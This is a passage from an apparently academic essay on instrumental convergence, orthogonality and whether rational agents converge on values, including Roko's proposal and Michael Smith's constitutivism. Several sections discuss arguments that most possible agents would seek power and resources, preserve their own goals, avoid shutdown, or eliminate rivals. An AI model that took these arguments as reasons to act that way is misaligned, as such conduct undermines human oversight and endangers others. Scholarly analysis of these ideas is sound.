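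The fork is different because going right leaves the agent a later choice, which it will make according to its own desires. Gallow gives a similar example in which an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. The agent is equally likely to prefer either prize, but much less likely to prefer today's to every prize still to come. So even an agent with random desires is more likely to choose acts that lead to more choices. Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires and, on a further assumption about how desires are distributed, towards leaving less to chance. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking.

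In a case from Gallow, the option that can lead to more choices is the one that risks the agent's survival. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same two options again. Because roulette can lead to further choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option.

The case for resources has another problem. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with vast resources than with none, but someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. So the claim that resources are useful to nearly everyone may be true when the alternative is having none but false when it is having a moderate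 amount.

Bostrom could reply that an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to count them again and again, since each check slightly raises its confidence that it has succeeded. He adds the condition that gathering the resources has no relevant downside for the agent. Sharadin answers that pursuing vast resources is usually harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in worse ways, so an agent may have reason to settle for less even if it could always find some use for more. Sharadin seems right about most agents in most situations. But if the downsides really were negligible, Bostrom's reply would work for a great many goals.

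Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions the way Turner and colleagues count goals. They treat shutdown as a single state with no exit. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within it but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the same theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

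The same thing can happen at the fork. With one outcome on the left and nine on the right, 90 per cent of rankings favour going right. Suppose we now describe the left outcome more finely, as a choice among 18 outcomes that differ only in how many sheep the agent counts. If every ranking of the resulting 27 outcomes is equally likely, two thirds of them (18/27) favour going left.

A defender could say that sensible agents would not care how many sheep they counted, so the 18 outcomes should be treated as one. Thorstad has sympathy for this answer, but notes that it gives up the counting argument, because we would first have to know what agents care about. This problem is worse for Roko than for someone predicting how AI systems will behave. A forecaster can study which differences real systems respond to, but if the agent class contains all possible minds, some of them care intensely about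 the number of sheep.

Thorstad also objects that shuffled goals are little evidence about any actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a goal that favours robbery, but it does not follow that he could easily have had that goal. This is a good objection to a forecast of what actual agents will do, but it matters less to a theorist who counts all possible agents, because they include the robber however unlikely he was to exist.

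The factual claim holds only in a fairly weak form. Nearly every agent would take some free resources over none, and most would keep their options open, other things being equal. These two preferences may be enough to give Roko something to recommend.

### Driving with no destination

Yudkowsky's main objection to the recommendation builds on his earlier example of the car, which people want for different reasons. Nearly every intelligent agent finds travel useful. If whatever nearly every agent finds useful is worth wanting for its own sake, we should value travel in itself, and we could satisfy that value by driving around with nowhere to go.

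But travel is useful to those agents because they have destinations. Yudkowsky describes the mistake as losing one's purpose and as counting the same value twice. For an example of the double counting, suppose Ana assigns a value of 10 to attending a dinner party. Walking gives her a 95 per cent chance of arriving in time, for an expected value of 9.5. Driving gives her a 90 per cent chance because of the traffic, for an expected value of 9, so she should walk.

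Now suppose she notices how useful driving is to everyone, and decides to value it for its own sake at 9 as well. Driving now scores 18 and walking still scores 9.5, so she drives, and is more likely to miss the party. Any final value above 0.5 would have changed her choice. If the host then cancels the party, walking there is worth nothing but driving is still worth 9, so she drives there anyway.

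Roko could avoid the double counting by making universal instrumental values replace our other final values, and Yudkowsky reads him as holding that we should get all our final values this way. But then we would no longer value the party, which was the reason for driving. Richard Hollerith's related proposal, "goal system zero", illustrates the result. It directs an agent to improve its knowledge of physics and to make whatever process carries out its goals more secure and robust, probably by sending machines out from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. Yudkowsky pictures the outcome of an AI with Roko's values as starships flying around with no destination.

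Some people enjoy driving for its own sake, and one commenter defended Roko by pointing out that people like learning how to do things. Another suggested that Roko might have been trying to preserve something real, since life might lack something if every wish came true instantly and without effort. Both suggestions are plausible accounts of what humans want, but they appeal to final desires that humans already have. Those desires would be just as good a reason to value skill or effort if no other kind of agent found either useful.

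A theory can also use all-purpose means without treating them as ends. Sharadin cites John Rawls, whose "primary goods" are things that a rational and reasonable person would want whatever their idea of a good life. Rawls used them to work out which principles of justice people would choose. In his theory, people still have their own ideas of a good life, and primary goods matter because they help people pursue those ideas.

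### Reasons to keep or change one's goals

Agents sometimes have reasons to acquire new final desires. Bostrom describes people who may not particularly like children but decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. He also imagines an agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it. The agent might choose to make keeping its commitments a final goal and let potential partners verify the change.

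In the second case, the agent's present goals give it a reason to acquire the new goal. Roko's recommendation offers no such reason. A paperclip collector that learns most agents find travel useful would not gain any paperclips by coming to love travel. It would probably have fewer, since it would spend some of its time travelling.

Keeping one's final goals is also on Bostrom's list of convergent means, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. Gallow's results support this in simple cases. Suppose an agent will certainly choose prize *a* if it changes its desires, but can choose either *a* or *b* if it keeps them. As at the fork, one option leads to one outcome and the other leaves a choice of two. If the agent may also care whether its desires change, and every ranking of the three outcomes is equally likely, two thirds of agents will keep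 their desires.

This makes Roko's recommendation hard to reconcile with his test. To follow it, an agent has to change its final goals, which most agents have a reason to avoid. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. If they are right, an agent might adopt Roko's values without being irrational, but it would still need some reason to do so.

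### Creativity and the destruction of rivals

Yudkowsky suspected that Roko would reject "drive a car" as a universal instrumental value because it made him uncomfortable, rather than by applying a procedure he had written down beforehand. Roko accepted creativity, one of his own candidates, because it caused no such discomfort.

It isn't obvious that creativity is useful to nearly every agent. An agent that wants to count grains of sand, and already has a reliable method, may have little use for new ideas. One commenter proposed another candidate, destroying all other agents whose goals might differ from one's own, and it has at least as good a claim. Bostrom likewise holds that even an agent that only wants to calculate the digits of pi would in many situations have reason to eliminate potential threats, if it could. But killing one's political opponents is not generally right, however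 useful it might be.

Another commenter replied that destroying everyone else is usually a poor plan. Animals rarely wage war on all the other members of their species, because the effort and risk are too great and they have better uses for their time. This is reasonable as a point about animals, and it fits Sharadin's argument that usefulness depends on the alternatives. But it makes the wrongness of killing depend on how difficult and risky killing is. If a new weapon made it easy and safe to eliminate rivals, more agents would find doing so useful, and the theory would come closer to implying that it is good.

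Roko could restrict the list to means that harm nobody, or to those that most people find admirable on reflection. Creativity might then stay on the list, and extermination would not. But harm or admiration would then determine which means count as good, and Roko would have to justify using that standard. He could not justify it by the convergence of agents on the same means, because they may converge on extermination too.

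### Power for whom

The most damaging objection to the claim of agreement came from Carl, a commenter on Roko's blog. Roko had written that if agents with different goals want the same means, a very large collection of them will agree on the right thing to do. Carl asked him to consider agent X, which wants as much suffering and as little pleasure as possible, and agent Y, which wants the reverse. Each wants agents that share its goals to be powerful, and would accept less power in the world overall if that served its goals better.

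Suppose each unit of power lets X create one unit of suffering, or lets Y create one unit of pleasure. Both begin with 10 units, so suffering and pleasure are equal. A war would leave X with 6 units and Y with 2, reducing their total power from 20 units to 8. But suffering would then exceed pleasure by 4, so X prefers the war. Although both agents find power useful, X is willing to give up some of its own to destroy more of Y's.

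This is like Ana and Ben each wanting to eat the only slice of cake. X and Y want the same kind of thing, power for oneself, but no distribution of power satisfies both.

Roko replied that his wording had been ambiguous. He meant that a very large set of agents, "each considered in isolation", would have the same idea of the right thing to do. On this reading, X and Y, each asked separately what it should do, would both answer that it should gain power. This makes the claim of agreement easier to defend, and it fits the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which concern a single agent choosing among the states of its environment.

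But the reply leaves Roko with two readings of "power is good". On the first, each agent should seek power for itself. The agents may agree on that rule, but under it X should seek what Y has reason to prevent, and the rule does not settle which of them should have the power. On the second, power is good whoever has it. That would give X and Y a common standard, but the fact that agents find power useful as a means no longer supports it, because X has no instrumental reason to want Y to be powerful.

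Considering agents in isolation also leaves out much of what an ethical theory has to deal with. Ana asked whether she may break a promise to Ben, but an isolated agent has nobody to make promises to. Some of the more appealing convergent means disappear too. Sharadin describes a common reading of Kant's argument for helping others, which says that people with almost any goals will sometimes need help, and so have reason to want a world where people are willing to give it. Like Roko's argument, this one starts from what many different agents have reason to want, but it only works if they live among one another.

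## Whether fully rational agents would want the same things

Roko looked for agreement in what agents want as a means, whereas Smith looked for it in what fully rational agents want for its own sake. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that people who reason well revise their final desires as well as their plans, and that anyone who did this perfectly would end up wanting the same things done in the same circumstances, whatever they had wanted at the start. On this view, an agent that wants paperclips and is brilliant at getting them would not count as fully rational until it had also examined that desire.

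### The moral problem

The book's title refers to the apparent clash between three claims Smith set out in 1989: moral judgements express beliefs, they motivate the people who make them, and motivation requires desire. *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* (Strandberg 2024) quotes the 1994 wording, in which the beliefs are about an objective matter of fact and only a practically irrational person can make a moral judgement without being motivated.

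Smith's solution is to analyse rightness in terms of normative reasons, which are considerations that justify an action, as opposed to the desires and beliefs that cause it. If it is right for Ana to keep her promise, she has a normative reason to keep it. She has that reason if and only if a fully rational Ana would want the actual Ana to keep it. So keeping the promise is right if and only if she has that reason and keeping promises is the sort of thing morality concerns.

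It follows that someone who believes that keeping the promise is right but has no desire to keep it is irrational. Smith thinks it is incoherent for people not to want what they believe they would want if their desires were fully coherent. Strandberg objects that this introduces a second standard of rationality, which can conflict with the first. If Ana wrongly believes that her rational self would want something, she meets the second standard by wanting it and the first by not wanting it.

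Hubin and Strandberg both report Smith's conditions for full rationality, which he adapted from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all relevant true beliefs, and deliberates correctly, which includes imagining the options properly and choosing effective means. Smith adds that the agent must try to justify her desires systematically, giving some up and acquiring others until they form a more coherent and unified set. Hubin gives an example favorable to Smith, in which two people want their friends to flourish but have no such desire for strangers. When they try to unify their desires, they find no difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, and both come to want everyone to flourish.

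For Smith, the fully rational self advises the actual person rather than setting an example to follow. He imagines someone who has just lost a humiliating game of squash and badly wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. His fully rational self would be calm enough to walk over and shake hands, but would want the actual, furious player to leave the court.

### Agreement that could not have failed

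Agreement among everyone who exists would not satisfy Smith. He describes a world in which every actual agent wants only as much pleasure as possible. We can compare it with a second world in which everyone wants only as much knowledge as possible. The agents within each world agree perfectly. If that agreement settled what was right there, replacing a library with a pleasure garden could be right in the first world and wrong in the second, merely because the inhabitants wanted different things. Smith regards this as a form of relativism.

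The agreement in each world is contingent, meaning it could have failed to hold. Smith wants necessary agreement, so he counts possible agents as well as actual ones. An agent from the first world and an agent from the second want different things. If there is a fact about which of these things is desirable, at least one of the two agents is not fully rational.

A billion fully rational agents who agree count for nothing if there could be one more who does not.

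It is hard to see what would produce agreement on this scale. Information about means would not, and neither would coherence, since people can coherently want different things. In 1994 Smith appealed to beliefs about what is desirable. People argue about these beliefs and change their minds, and he argued that their desires change too, because it is incoherent to believe that something is desirable and not want it. He expected these beliefs to converge as religion lost influence and people became better at critical thinking, and at the limit ideal reasoners would all share them.

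### Tastes and ideals

Rational agents might also agree only on things too general to matter. Sobel allows that every rational agent may want to avoid mistakes, but nothing about promises or cruelty follows from that. Agreement on more specific objects of desire might well amount to moral agreement, but it would be very surprising. Sobel reads Smith as claiming that fully rational agents would agree in all their desires, at whatever level of description Smith has in mind. Sobel adds that unless Smith fixes that level in advance, he can answer every apparent disagreement by moving to a vaguer description.

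Differences in taste seem to make it impossible for all fully rational agents to want the same things, since nobody expects good reasoning to make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith replies that such preferences are part of an agent's circumstances. Suppose Ana prefers wine and Ben prefers beer. Ben can agree that if he preferred wine, the good wine at the local bar would be a reason for him to go there. So they agree about what to do in Ana's circumstances, which include liking wine, and in Ben's. Sobel thinks this is a strength of Smith's theory, because it handles tastes as well as rival theories do.

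It does not work for every preference. Allan Gibbard, whom Sobel quotes, distinguishes tastes from ideals. His dislike of spinach is a taste, and he is willing to eat spinach if he comes to like it. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, and he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be.

Smith needs rational agents to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then to have the same ideals. If every preference were a taste, rational agents could agree easily, because each would want to satisfy whatever preferences they had. But they would then also agree that someone who wanted to be cruel should be cruel, and a person's reasons would depend on the desires they happened to start with, which is the Humean theory Smith rejects.

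Some ideals have little to do with morality. A man may now want to dress fashionably even if he later stops caring about clothes, without thinking that people who dress badly are immoral or irrational. Gibbard calls such ideals existential because they concern what kind of person to be. Sobel points out that for agents to agree fully, reasoning would have to eliminate these ideals, or at least show that their holders are wrong to think them optional. That is a demanding requirement, and it is not obvious why the wrongness of cruelty should depend on whether reasoning can meet it.

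Strandberg has a related worry about treating desires as circumstances. Suppose two people lose the same squash match, but only one wants to hit the winner. Fully rational advisors might all agree that the angry player should leave and the calm one should shake hands. But then what each player should do depends on what he actually wants, and Smith wanted moral reasons to be independent of that. Strandberg finds it strained to call a person's own desires part of his circumstances. Doing so seems harmless for the squash player, who can plan around a bad temper as he would a bad knee. It becomes a problem if the advisor must also accommodate a desire to be cruel, which only a prior distinction between tastes and ideals can prevent.

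### A parent's reasons

Love for one's own child is hard to classify either way. Dalsotto (2018), in *Is Convergence in Desires Possible?*, describes Smith's example of a parent on a beach who can swim one way to save two strangers or the other way to save her child. Smith holds that the parent has two reasons, one to save people in general and one to save her own child in particular. He thinks this is compatible with convergence because anyone in her place would have the same special reason to save their own child.

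In *Convergence and the agent's point of view*, Howard (2024) argues that the two ideas in the title are much harder to reconcile than Smith supposed. Smith holds that what we have reason to do is what it is desirable that we do, and that what is desirable is the same for everyone. Howard extends the case of a parent whose child is drowning by adding a second parent, whose child is also drowning, and a single life-preserver that can save only one of the children.

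If both parents' special reasons are genuine, it is desirable that the first parent's child is saved rather than the second's, and also that the second's is saved rather than the first's. Since "desirable" means the same for both parents, Howard thinks both claims could be true only if the two rescues were equally desirable. A bystander might well see them that way, but the special reasons were supposed to capture how the parents see them, and those reasons disappear if the rescues are equally desirable. Smith has already accepted that the special reasons are real, so it would be inconsistent for him to reply that they are a bias careful reasoning would remove. He could let what is desirable vary from parent to parent, but he introduced convergence to avoid that.

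Howard's own solution is that rational agents agree on the value of certain aims, and that an aim depends partly on how a person thinks of it. Suppose a trick of the light makes a father see his own child twice, so he thinks that two children are drowning, his own and a stranger's. "Save my child" and "save the stranger's child" would then pick out the same rescue, but Howard thinks the first aim is more worthy of the father's desire. He also holds that nobody else can have the aim that the father expresses by "save my child". Everyone can therefore agree that each parent's aim is especially valuable, although only that parent can adopt it.

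Howard says that his colleagues are usually reluctant to accept that an outcome can be better under one description than under another. Even if their reluctance is mistaken, his solution preserves agreement about the value of the two aims but does not settle who should have the life-preserver. Similarly, Ana and Ben can agree that wanting cake is reasonable while each wants to eat the same slice.

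### Whether anyone has reasons without agreement

Sobel also asks why Smith thinks there are no normative reasons at all unless rational agents converge. He finds two arguments in the book.

One argument is that people who discuss reasons take themselves to be discussing the same thing. If "a reason" meant a reason relative to the speaker's own desires, Ana could say there was a reason to take a holiday and Ben could deny it without contradicting her. Sobel replies that they can both be talking about Ana's reasons. Whether she would want a holiday after deliberating properly is a fact about her, and Ben can be wrong about it, just as he can be wrong about how red wine affects her.

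Smith also argues that without convergence, a person's reasons would depend on desires she merely happens to have, and that such arbitrary desires cannot justify anything. This assumes what his opponents deny. A preference for chocolate over vanilla is arbitrary in the sense that one could be fully rational without it, but it still seems a good reason to order chocolate.

Sobel then considers a woman who deliberates exactly as Smith recommends and discovers that other rational agents have arrived at different desires. On Smith's theory, she has no reason to do anything, not even to avoid pain or to choose a flavour she likes over one that disgusts her. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously. Hubin considers it a serious drawback, and would rather accept that reasons can be relative to what a person wants.

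Sobel suggests a more modest version, on which a person has a reason to do something if and only if all rational agents would want it done in her circumstances. Disagreement about justice would not affect her reason to avoid pain. This is a clear improvement, but Sobel rejects it too, because each reason would still depend on there being no possible rational agent who dissents. A single possible agent with an ideal of enduring pain might be enough to take away everyone's reason to avoid it.

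### The evidence from history

Smith offered some evidence that rational agents would converge. Moral argument tends to produce agreement, and he thought the best explanation was that people were converging on "extremely unobvious *a priori* moral truths", truths one can know by reasoning alone. Dalsotto lists three supporting points: people already agree enough to share words such as "courage" and "brutality"; earlier disputes that looked as entrenched as ours ended, partly through argument; and some of today's disputes persist because people have not been able to debate them freely.

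Sobel replies that much of the agreement in history had causes other than facts and logic. Speakers relied on false claims and bad logic, addressed people who were badly placed to object, or were persuasive for reasons unrelated to their arguments. Often their listeners already shared their moral vocabulary and education. Shared words like "brutality" do show agreement, but people need to agree to some extent before they can share such words, so the words are poor evidence that argument created the agreement. Sobel asks for cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic.

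Smith also approved of Derek Parfit's remark that non-religious ethics is very young and we cannot yet predict whether everyone will come to agree. This is a fair reason not to give up hope of agreement. But as Sobel points out, much past agreement relied on religious authority, so it is weak evidence of what agents would conclude without that authority.

Even a much better historical record would cover only humans. Dalsotto adapts a thought experiment from David Enoch, in which people pick a whole number from 0 to 10. If five people picked independently, with each number equally likely, the chance that they would all match is 1 in 14,641 (11⁴). If a large crowd all picked 7, we would look for an explanation and might find one in the human brain. But facts about human brains couldn't explain why every possible person, human or not, picked 7.

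The calculation shows that agreement on this scale among rational agents would need an explanation. It does not show that such agreement is unlikely, because final desires are not picked at random. Enoch suggests that rational agents might agree because they detect facts about what is desirable that do not depend on anyone's desires. Smith cannot give this explanation, because on his theory facts about what is desirable consist in what rational agents would want.

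Dalsotto thinks Smith could add a standard for correct desires, such as maximising utility or following Kant's categorical imperative. Agents who applied the same standard would probably agree. But Smith would have to show that rationality requires that standard, and if he could, he would hardly need to appeal to convergence. Hubin notes that if we had an independent definition of a correct desire, we could use it to define value directly.

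### How good reasoning could divide people

Hubin is more pessimistic than Sobel, though he accepts that learning the facts can change final desires. A man who loves dangerous sports may discover that they frighten his family, and try to lose the desire because he cares more about his family. Another may find that wanting his own happiness for its own sake makes him seem selfish, so that nobody trusts him and he is less happy. He then has a reason to change that desire in order to satisfy it. But in both cases the information gives the man a reason to change only because of a desire he already has, whether another desire or the one he has reason to change. Agents with different desires might learn the same facts and change in different ways, or not at all.

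Hubin compares someone who wants other people to flourish with someone who wants them to suffer and die, in both cases for its own sake. He sees no reason to believe that the two would ever agree, even if they had all the facts and unlimited time to unify their desires. Perhaps no human is quite like the second person, or perhaps any such human has other desires that would eventually lead them to agree with the first. Smith could not use either possibility to support his view, because the agreement would then depend on a lucky fact about human nature.

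Good reasoning might even increase disagreement. Suppose one person favours a slightly more progressive income tax than another. As they learn more and make their views more systematic, the first might become committed to a radically equal society and the second to free markets, leaving them much further apart on tax. Hubin thinks this could happen to at least some possible agents, and one such pair would be enough to refute Smith.

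There may also be no single best way to unify one person's desires. Hubin describes someone who wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. He asks what mistake this person is making, and why it would be more rational to like all berries and no citrus fruit.

The same case shows how reasoning might lead to more than one result. Wanting all the berries and no citrus fruit means changing two of the five desires, those about blackberries and oranges. Wanting all five fruits also means changing two, those about blackberries and tangerines. Both results are tidy. One could prefer the second because "all fruit" is the simpler rule, or the first because it still leaves some fruit unwanted, but Smith's conditions do not determine which consideration matters more. Hubin thinks it almost certain that some sets of desires can develop in two such ways without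 any error. If so, there may be no fact about what a person's fully rational self would want, even before anyone compares that self with other people.

### Agents who reason well and want terrible things

Gibbard's coherent Caligula, who wants to make others suffer as much as possible, is a counterexample to Smith if such an agent is possible. On Smith's theory, neither Caligula nor anyone else would then have a normative reason not to torture people, because fully rational agents would not all want to refrain.

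Smith's best reply is that describing an agent as coherent does not make him coherent. We can also describe a mathematician who has discovered the largest prime number, though no such person is possible. Smith could then look for the flaw in Caligula's desires. Caligula presumably dislikes his own pain but enjoys other people's. When he tries to unify his desires, he may find no relevant difference between his pain and theirs, just as the people in Hubin's example could find none between friends and strangers.

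But Caligula can remove the inconsistency either by coming to want nobody to suffer or by coming to want everyone to suffer, himself included. The second set of desires is horrible but no less unified than the first. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime, but nobody has derived a contradiction from Caligula's desires.

The philosopher Sharon Street discusses Caligula alongside harmless eccentrics, such as a person whose ruling aim is to count blades of grass and another who cares above all about clasping his hands. She holds that an agent's reasons depend on what that agent values, so an ideally coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. She tries to soften this conclusion by pointing out that real people are very unlikely to be so coherent, and she thinks that his reasons would seem less absurd to us if we imagined him in full detail. The first point would not help Smith,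 because he counts merely possible agents.

He has a better answer to the grass-counter. If she treats counting as a taste, other rational agents can agree that they would want to count grass too if they enjoyed it that much. She is a problem only if counting is an ideal for her, so that she now wants to keep counting even if she later loses interest. Such a person is odd, but it is hard to say what error in reasoning she has made.

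Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays is another of Street's eccentrics. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she considers a version of him who starts caring at midnight on Monday and regrets the agonising operation he arranged. Smith could reasonably call this incoherent, because the man's earlier and later desires conflict. That reply fails if the man still does not mind the pain when Tuesday comes. Smith could then appeal to his requirement that final desires be suitably general, and say that a desire with an exception for one day of the week is not general enough. But he would need to explain which exceptions are acceptable, and Hubin's questions about fruit apply to that explanation too.

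*The Intellectually Modest Criminal* describes a more realistic example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. A successful criminal sees no requirement to avoid harming people outside his organisation because he does not care about them. He has not overlooked any evidence or argument, made an error in reasoning, or given in to weakness of will.

Smith answered in 1994 that the criminal is intellectually arrogant. Many people have thought about whether it is acceptable to rob strangers, and the criminal gives their opinions no weight against his own. This is a plausible description of many actual criminals, but a modest criminal is easy to imagine. He could listen carefully, accept that his victims reason as well as he does, and still want their money. He can want it without believing that he is right and they are wrong, so he may have no opinion to be arrogant about. And if it were arrogant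 to keep one's own view when most other people disagree, an honest man in a society of thieves would be arrogant too.

### Smith's change of mind

Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith accepted that his answer was inadequate and that his argument for convergence had failed. The argument relied on people reasoning their way to reflective equilibrium, a state in which their principles and their judgements about cases fit together. But this method has a "garbage in, garbage out" problem, because its conclusions are only as credible as the beliefs people start with. Smith credits Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath with showing in 2010 how serious this is for him. His reasoning would have to go in a circle:

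- To show that there are moral facts, he has to show that ideal reasoners would converge.
- To show that, he has to say which reasoners are ideal, and they must be people who start from credible premises.
- The obvious account of a credible premise is one that leads to knowledge of what is desirable.
- But on his theory, what is desirable is whatever ideal reasoners would converge on wanting.

Smith illustrates the problem with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent philosophers, and each considers the other's premises and rejects them for reasons he finds satisfactory. Shinger becomes a utilitarian and wants as much total welfare as possible. Shcanlon becomes a contractualist and wants people to act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Shinger might let one person suffer badly to spare a vast number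 of people a slight annoyance, while Shcanlon might refuse.

If Shinger and Shcanlon are both ideal reasoners, then ideal reasoners do not converge on the same desires. If only Shinger is, Smith has to identify Shcanlon's mistake without assuming that utilitarianism is true. In 1994 Smith said that reasoners who go wrong are guilty of intellectual arrogance or group-think. He now concedes that he never explained what these vices are without presupposing which desires ideal reasoners would have. Sobel and Hubin had both warned that a theorist must not define good deliberation by its results. Smith had tried to avoid this, but it turned out that he had no other way to tell good deliberation from bad.

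The failure of an argument for convergence does not show that rational agents would disagree, but Smith sees that it creates a problem for him. He had argued that ordinary moral thought presupposes reasons that apply to everyone, whatever they want, and that such reasons exist only if rational agents necessarily converge. If he is right and there is no good case for convergence, then perhaps no moral claim is true. In 2001 Richard Joyce drew this conclusion, known as an error theory, from Smith's book, and Dalsotto agrees. One can avoid it by rejecting either of Smith's two assumptions, as Sobel and Hubin do when they deny that reasons require convergence.

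Smith has now partly accepted their view. He says he was wrong to require that all ideal agents agree about non-moral reasons, since even ideal agents may want to live in very different ways. So a person can have a reason to order chocolate even if another rational agent would not. He still requires every ideal agent to agree about moral reasons, and in this paper and *The Ethics of Agency* (2025) he tries to derive that agreement from what it is to be an agent.

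## Desires that every agent is said to need

Constitutivists hope to show that some desire or norm is part of being an agent, as aiming at checkmate is part of playing chess. Someone who moves the pieces without that aim is not playing chess, so we can know that all players share it without surveying them. Likewise, if a desire or norm is part of being an agent, every agent either has it or falls short as an agent. The theorist would then not need to weight agents or find evidence that they converge.

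Smith now relies on this strategy instead of his 1994 argument that good reasoning would lead everyone to the same desires. A familiar risk is that a constitutivist could assume the moral answer by building morality into the description of an agent.

### From good toasters to good agents

In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Smith (2013) borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea of a goodness-fixing kind, a kind whose nature sets a standard for its members. A toaster is a device for browning bread, so a good toaster browns it without burning it. Pebbles have no such standard, since no pebble is better at being a pebble than another. The standard need not be moral, since a good burglar is one who steals reliably and doesn't get caught.

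Smith defines an agent as a being that can realise its final desires in the light of its beliefs. A good agent therefore has, and exercises to a high degree, the capacities to know the world it lives in and to realise its final desires there. An ideal agent does both fully and robustly, meaning that it would still do both if its circumstances or desires were very different.

Smith accepts that, on this description alone, an ideal agent might have terrible desires and torture babies for fun. The orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect the same. But Smith argues that the two capacities require more than they seem to.

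1. **Conflict.** Suppose Ana wants, for its own sake, to believe right now that Ben has forgiven her. If she realises her desires robustly, she will believe it whether or not it is true. If she robustly knows her world, she will believe it only if it is true. When Ben is still angry, she cannot do both.
2. **The present self.** The conflict disappears if ideal agents have a stronger final desire not to interfere with their own present exercise of the capacity to know. Smith calls this desire dominant, because it overrides any desire that is not itself part of being ideal. Ana's wish to believe in Ben's forgiveness then gives way to the evidence.
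3. **The future self.** Someone who arranges to deceive herself next week seems no more ideal than someone who deceives herself today. The same goes for someone who sets traps to stop her future self from acting on new desires. So ideal agents also want to leave their later capacities alone, and to make sure that they still have them.
4. **Everyone else.** Smith thinks it would be ad hoc to stop at oneself. Ideal agents want not to interfere with anyone's exercise of these capacities, and want to help others to have them, wherever this depends on what they do.

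On Smith's theory, what is good relative to an agent is whatever the agent's ideal counterpart wants for its own sake. If every ideal counterpart wants to help and not to interfere, everyone has a reason to do so, whatever else they want.

Smith derives some familiar duties from this. A young man promises to meet a friend at the cinema, then stays at home because he doesn't feel like going. His friend has formed a false belief and spent her evening on a desire she had no chance of satisfying, so he has interfered with both of her capacities. Smith gives the same explanation of why lying, cheating and free-riding are wrong. A father who teaches his daughter that books are useless and that nobody outside the family deserves trust does a different kind of wrong, because he fails to help her develop the capacities.

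### Why an agent should preserve itself

A follower of Hume could accept the conflict in the first step and say that ideal agents are judged on both knowledge and realising desires, and that doing better on one sometimes means doing worse on the other. Smith replies that we should accept this division only if no other account makes the agent more unified. His preference for unity is reasonable, and it makes sense to give knowledge priority, because an agent with false beliefs will usually fail to get what it wants.

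The third step is more doubtful. The philosopher Michael Bukoski points out that a good missile destroys itself in hitting its target, and asks why a good agent should have to preserve its capacities. Lindeman answers this objection, among others from Bukoski, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*.

Lindeman replies that even a missile's guidance system has to last until it has done its job, and that an agent's job is never done. People want to be good neighbours and to care for their friends, and they never finish doing either. So an agent's capacities have to last indefinitely.

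This fits most human lives, but an agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on one island can finish. Lindeman could reply that the function of agency is to realise whatever final desires an agent has, and that satisfying one desire does not complete that function. But once this agent has counted every grain, it has no final desire left to realise, and it is hard to see what its capacities would still be for.

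### From oneself to others

Smith's main argument for the fourth step is about control. Ana directly controls only her present beliefs and desires. She can only influence the ones she will have next year, and she can influence Ben's too. Smith concludes that her relation to her later self is not deeply different from her relation to other people, so an ideal agent who cares about her later self must also care about other people.

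The two relations are alike in this respect, but they can also be compared in others. Next year Ana will probably still be pursuing her current projects, while Ben will be pursuing his own. If a good agent is one that realises its final desires, Ana has an obvious use for her own later capacities and may have none for Ben's. Bukoski objects that Smith either gives no reason to ignore such differences or assumes that everyone matters equally, which is a moral premise. Dalsotto (2018), in *Moral Objectivity, Convergence, and Desires*, agrees and adds that an appeal to consistency would not help, because someone who promotes their own welfare in every situation is just as systematic as someone who promotes everyone's.

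Smith's second argument is that agents depend on one another, so an agent that damages other people's capacities may damage its own. Davis (2016) also discusses this argument in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* Lindeman thinks it needs only two similarities between other people and Ana's later self, not the general claim that they are no different for her. Ana can influence both without directly controlling either, and she will depend on other people as her later self depends on her now. She cannot know whom she will depend on in future, and an ideal agent must have whatever it might need, however unlikely the need. So she is safer wanting everyone's capacities to be intact than deciding case by case.

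But in another possible future, Ben uses his well-developed capacities to stop her. Lindeman admits in a note that helping others may make them better at hindering us, and suggests that Smith might cover this by requiring agents to protect their future capacities only as far as possible. That requirement doesn't settle which possibility should count for more. If every possibility matters, however remote, the dangers of a capable Ben matter as much as the benefits. If likelihood matters, Ana should compare the probabilities. If Ben has a 10 per cent chance of saving her project and a 2 per cent chance of ruining it, and the stakes are equal, she has reason to keep him capable. With a rival, the probabilities might be reversed. An agent who reasoned like this would strengthen its allies and weaken its enemies, so its choices would be prudent but not impartial.

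Smith's 2024 version relies on the premise that, other things being equal, one account of ideal agency is better than another if its ideal agents more robustly do what they have most reason to do. On the Humean account, an ideal agent succeeds only if other people's desires happen to fit with its own, it can dominate them, or they are too far away to matter. On Smith's account, ideal agents live among other ideal agents, who all want to help and not to interfere. Self-control can restore these desires if an agent loses them, so the agents are less likely to stop one another. Smith's example of self-control is someone who pinches himself, and whose pain brings his desires back into line.

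To see what this comparison supports, suppose Ana and Ben each have a project. The table gives their chances of success as percentages, with Ana's first.

| | Ben leaves Ana alone | Ben interferes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana leaves Ben alone** | 90, 90 | 50, 95 |
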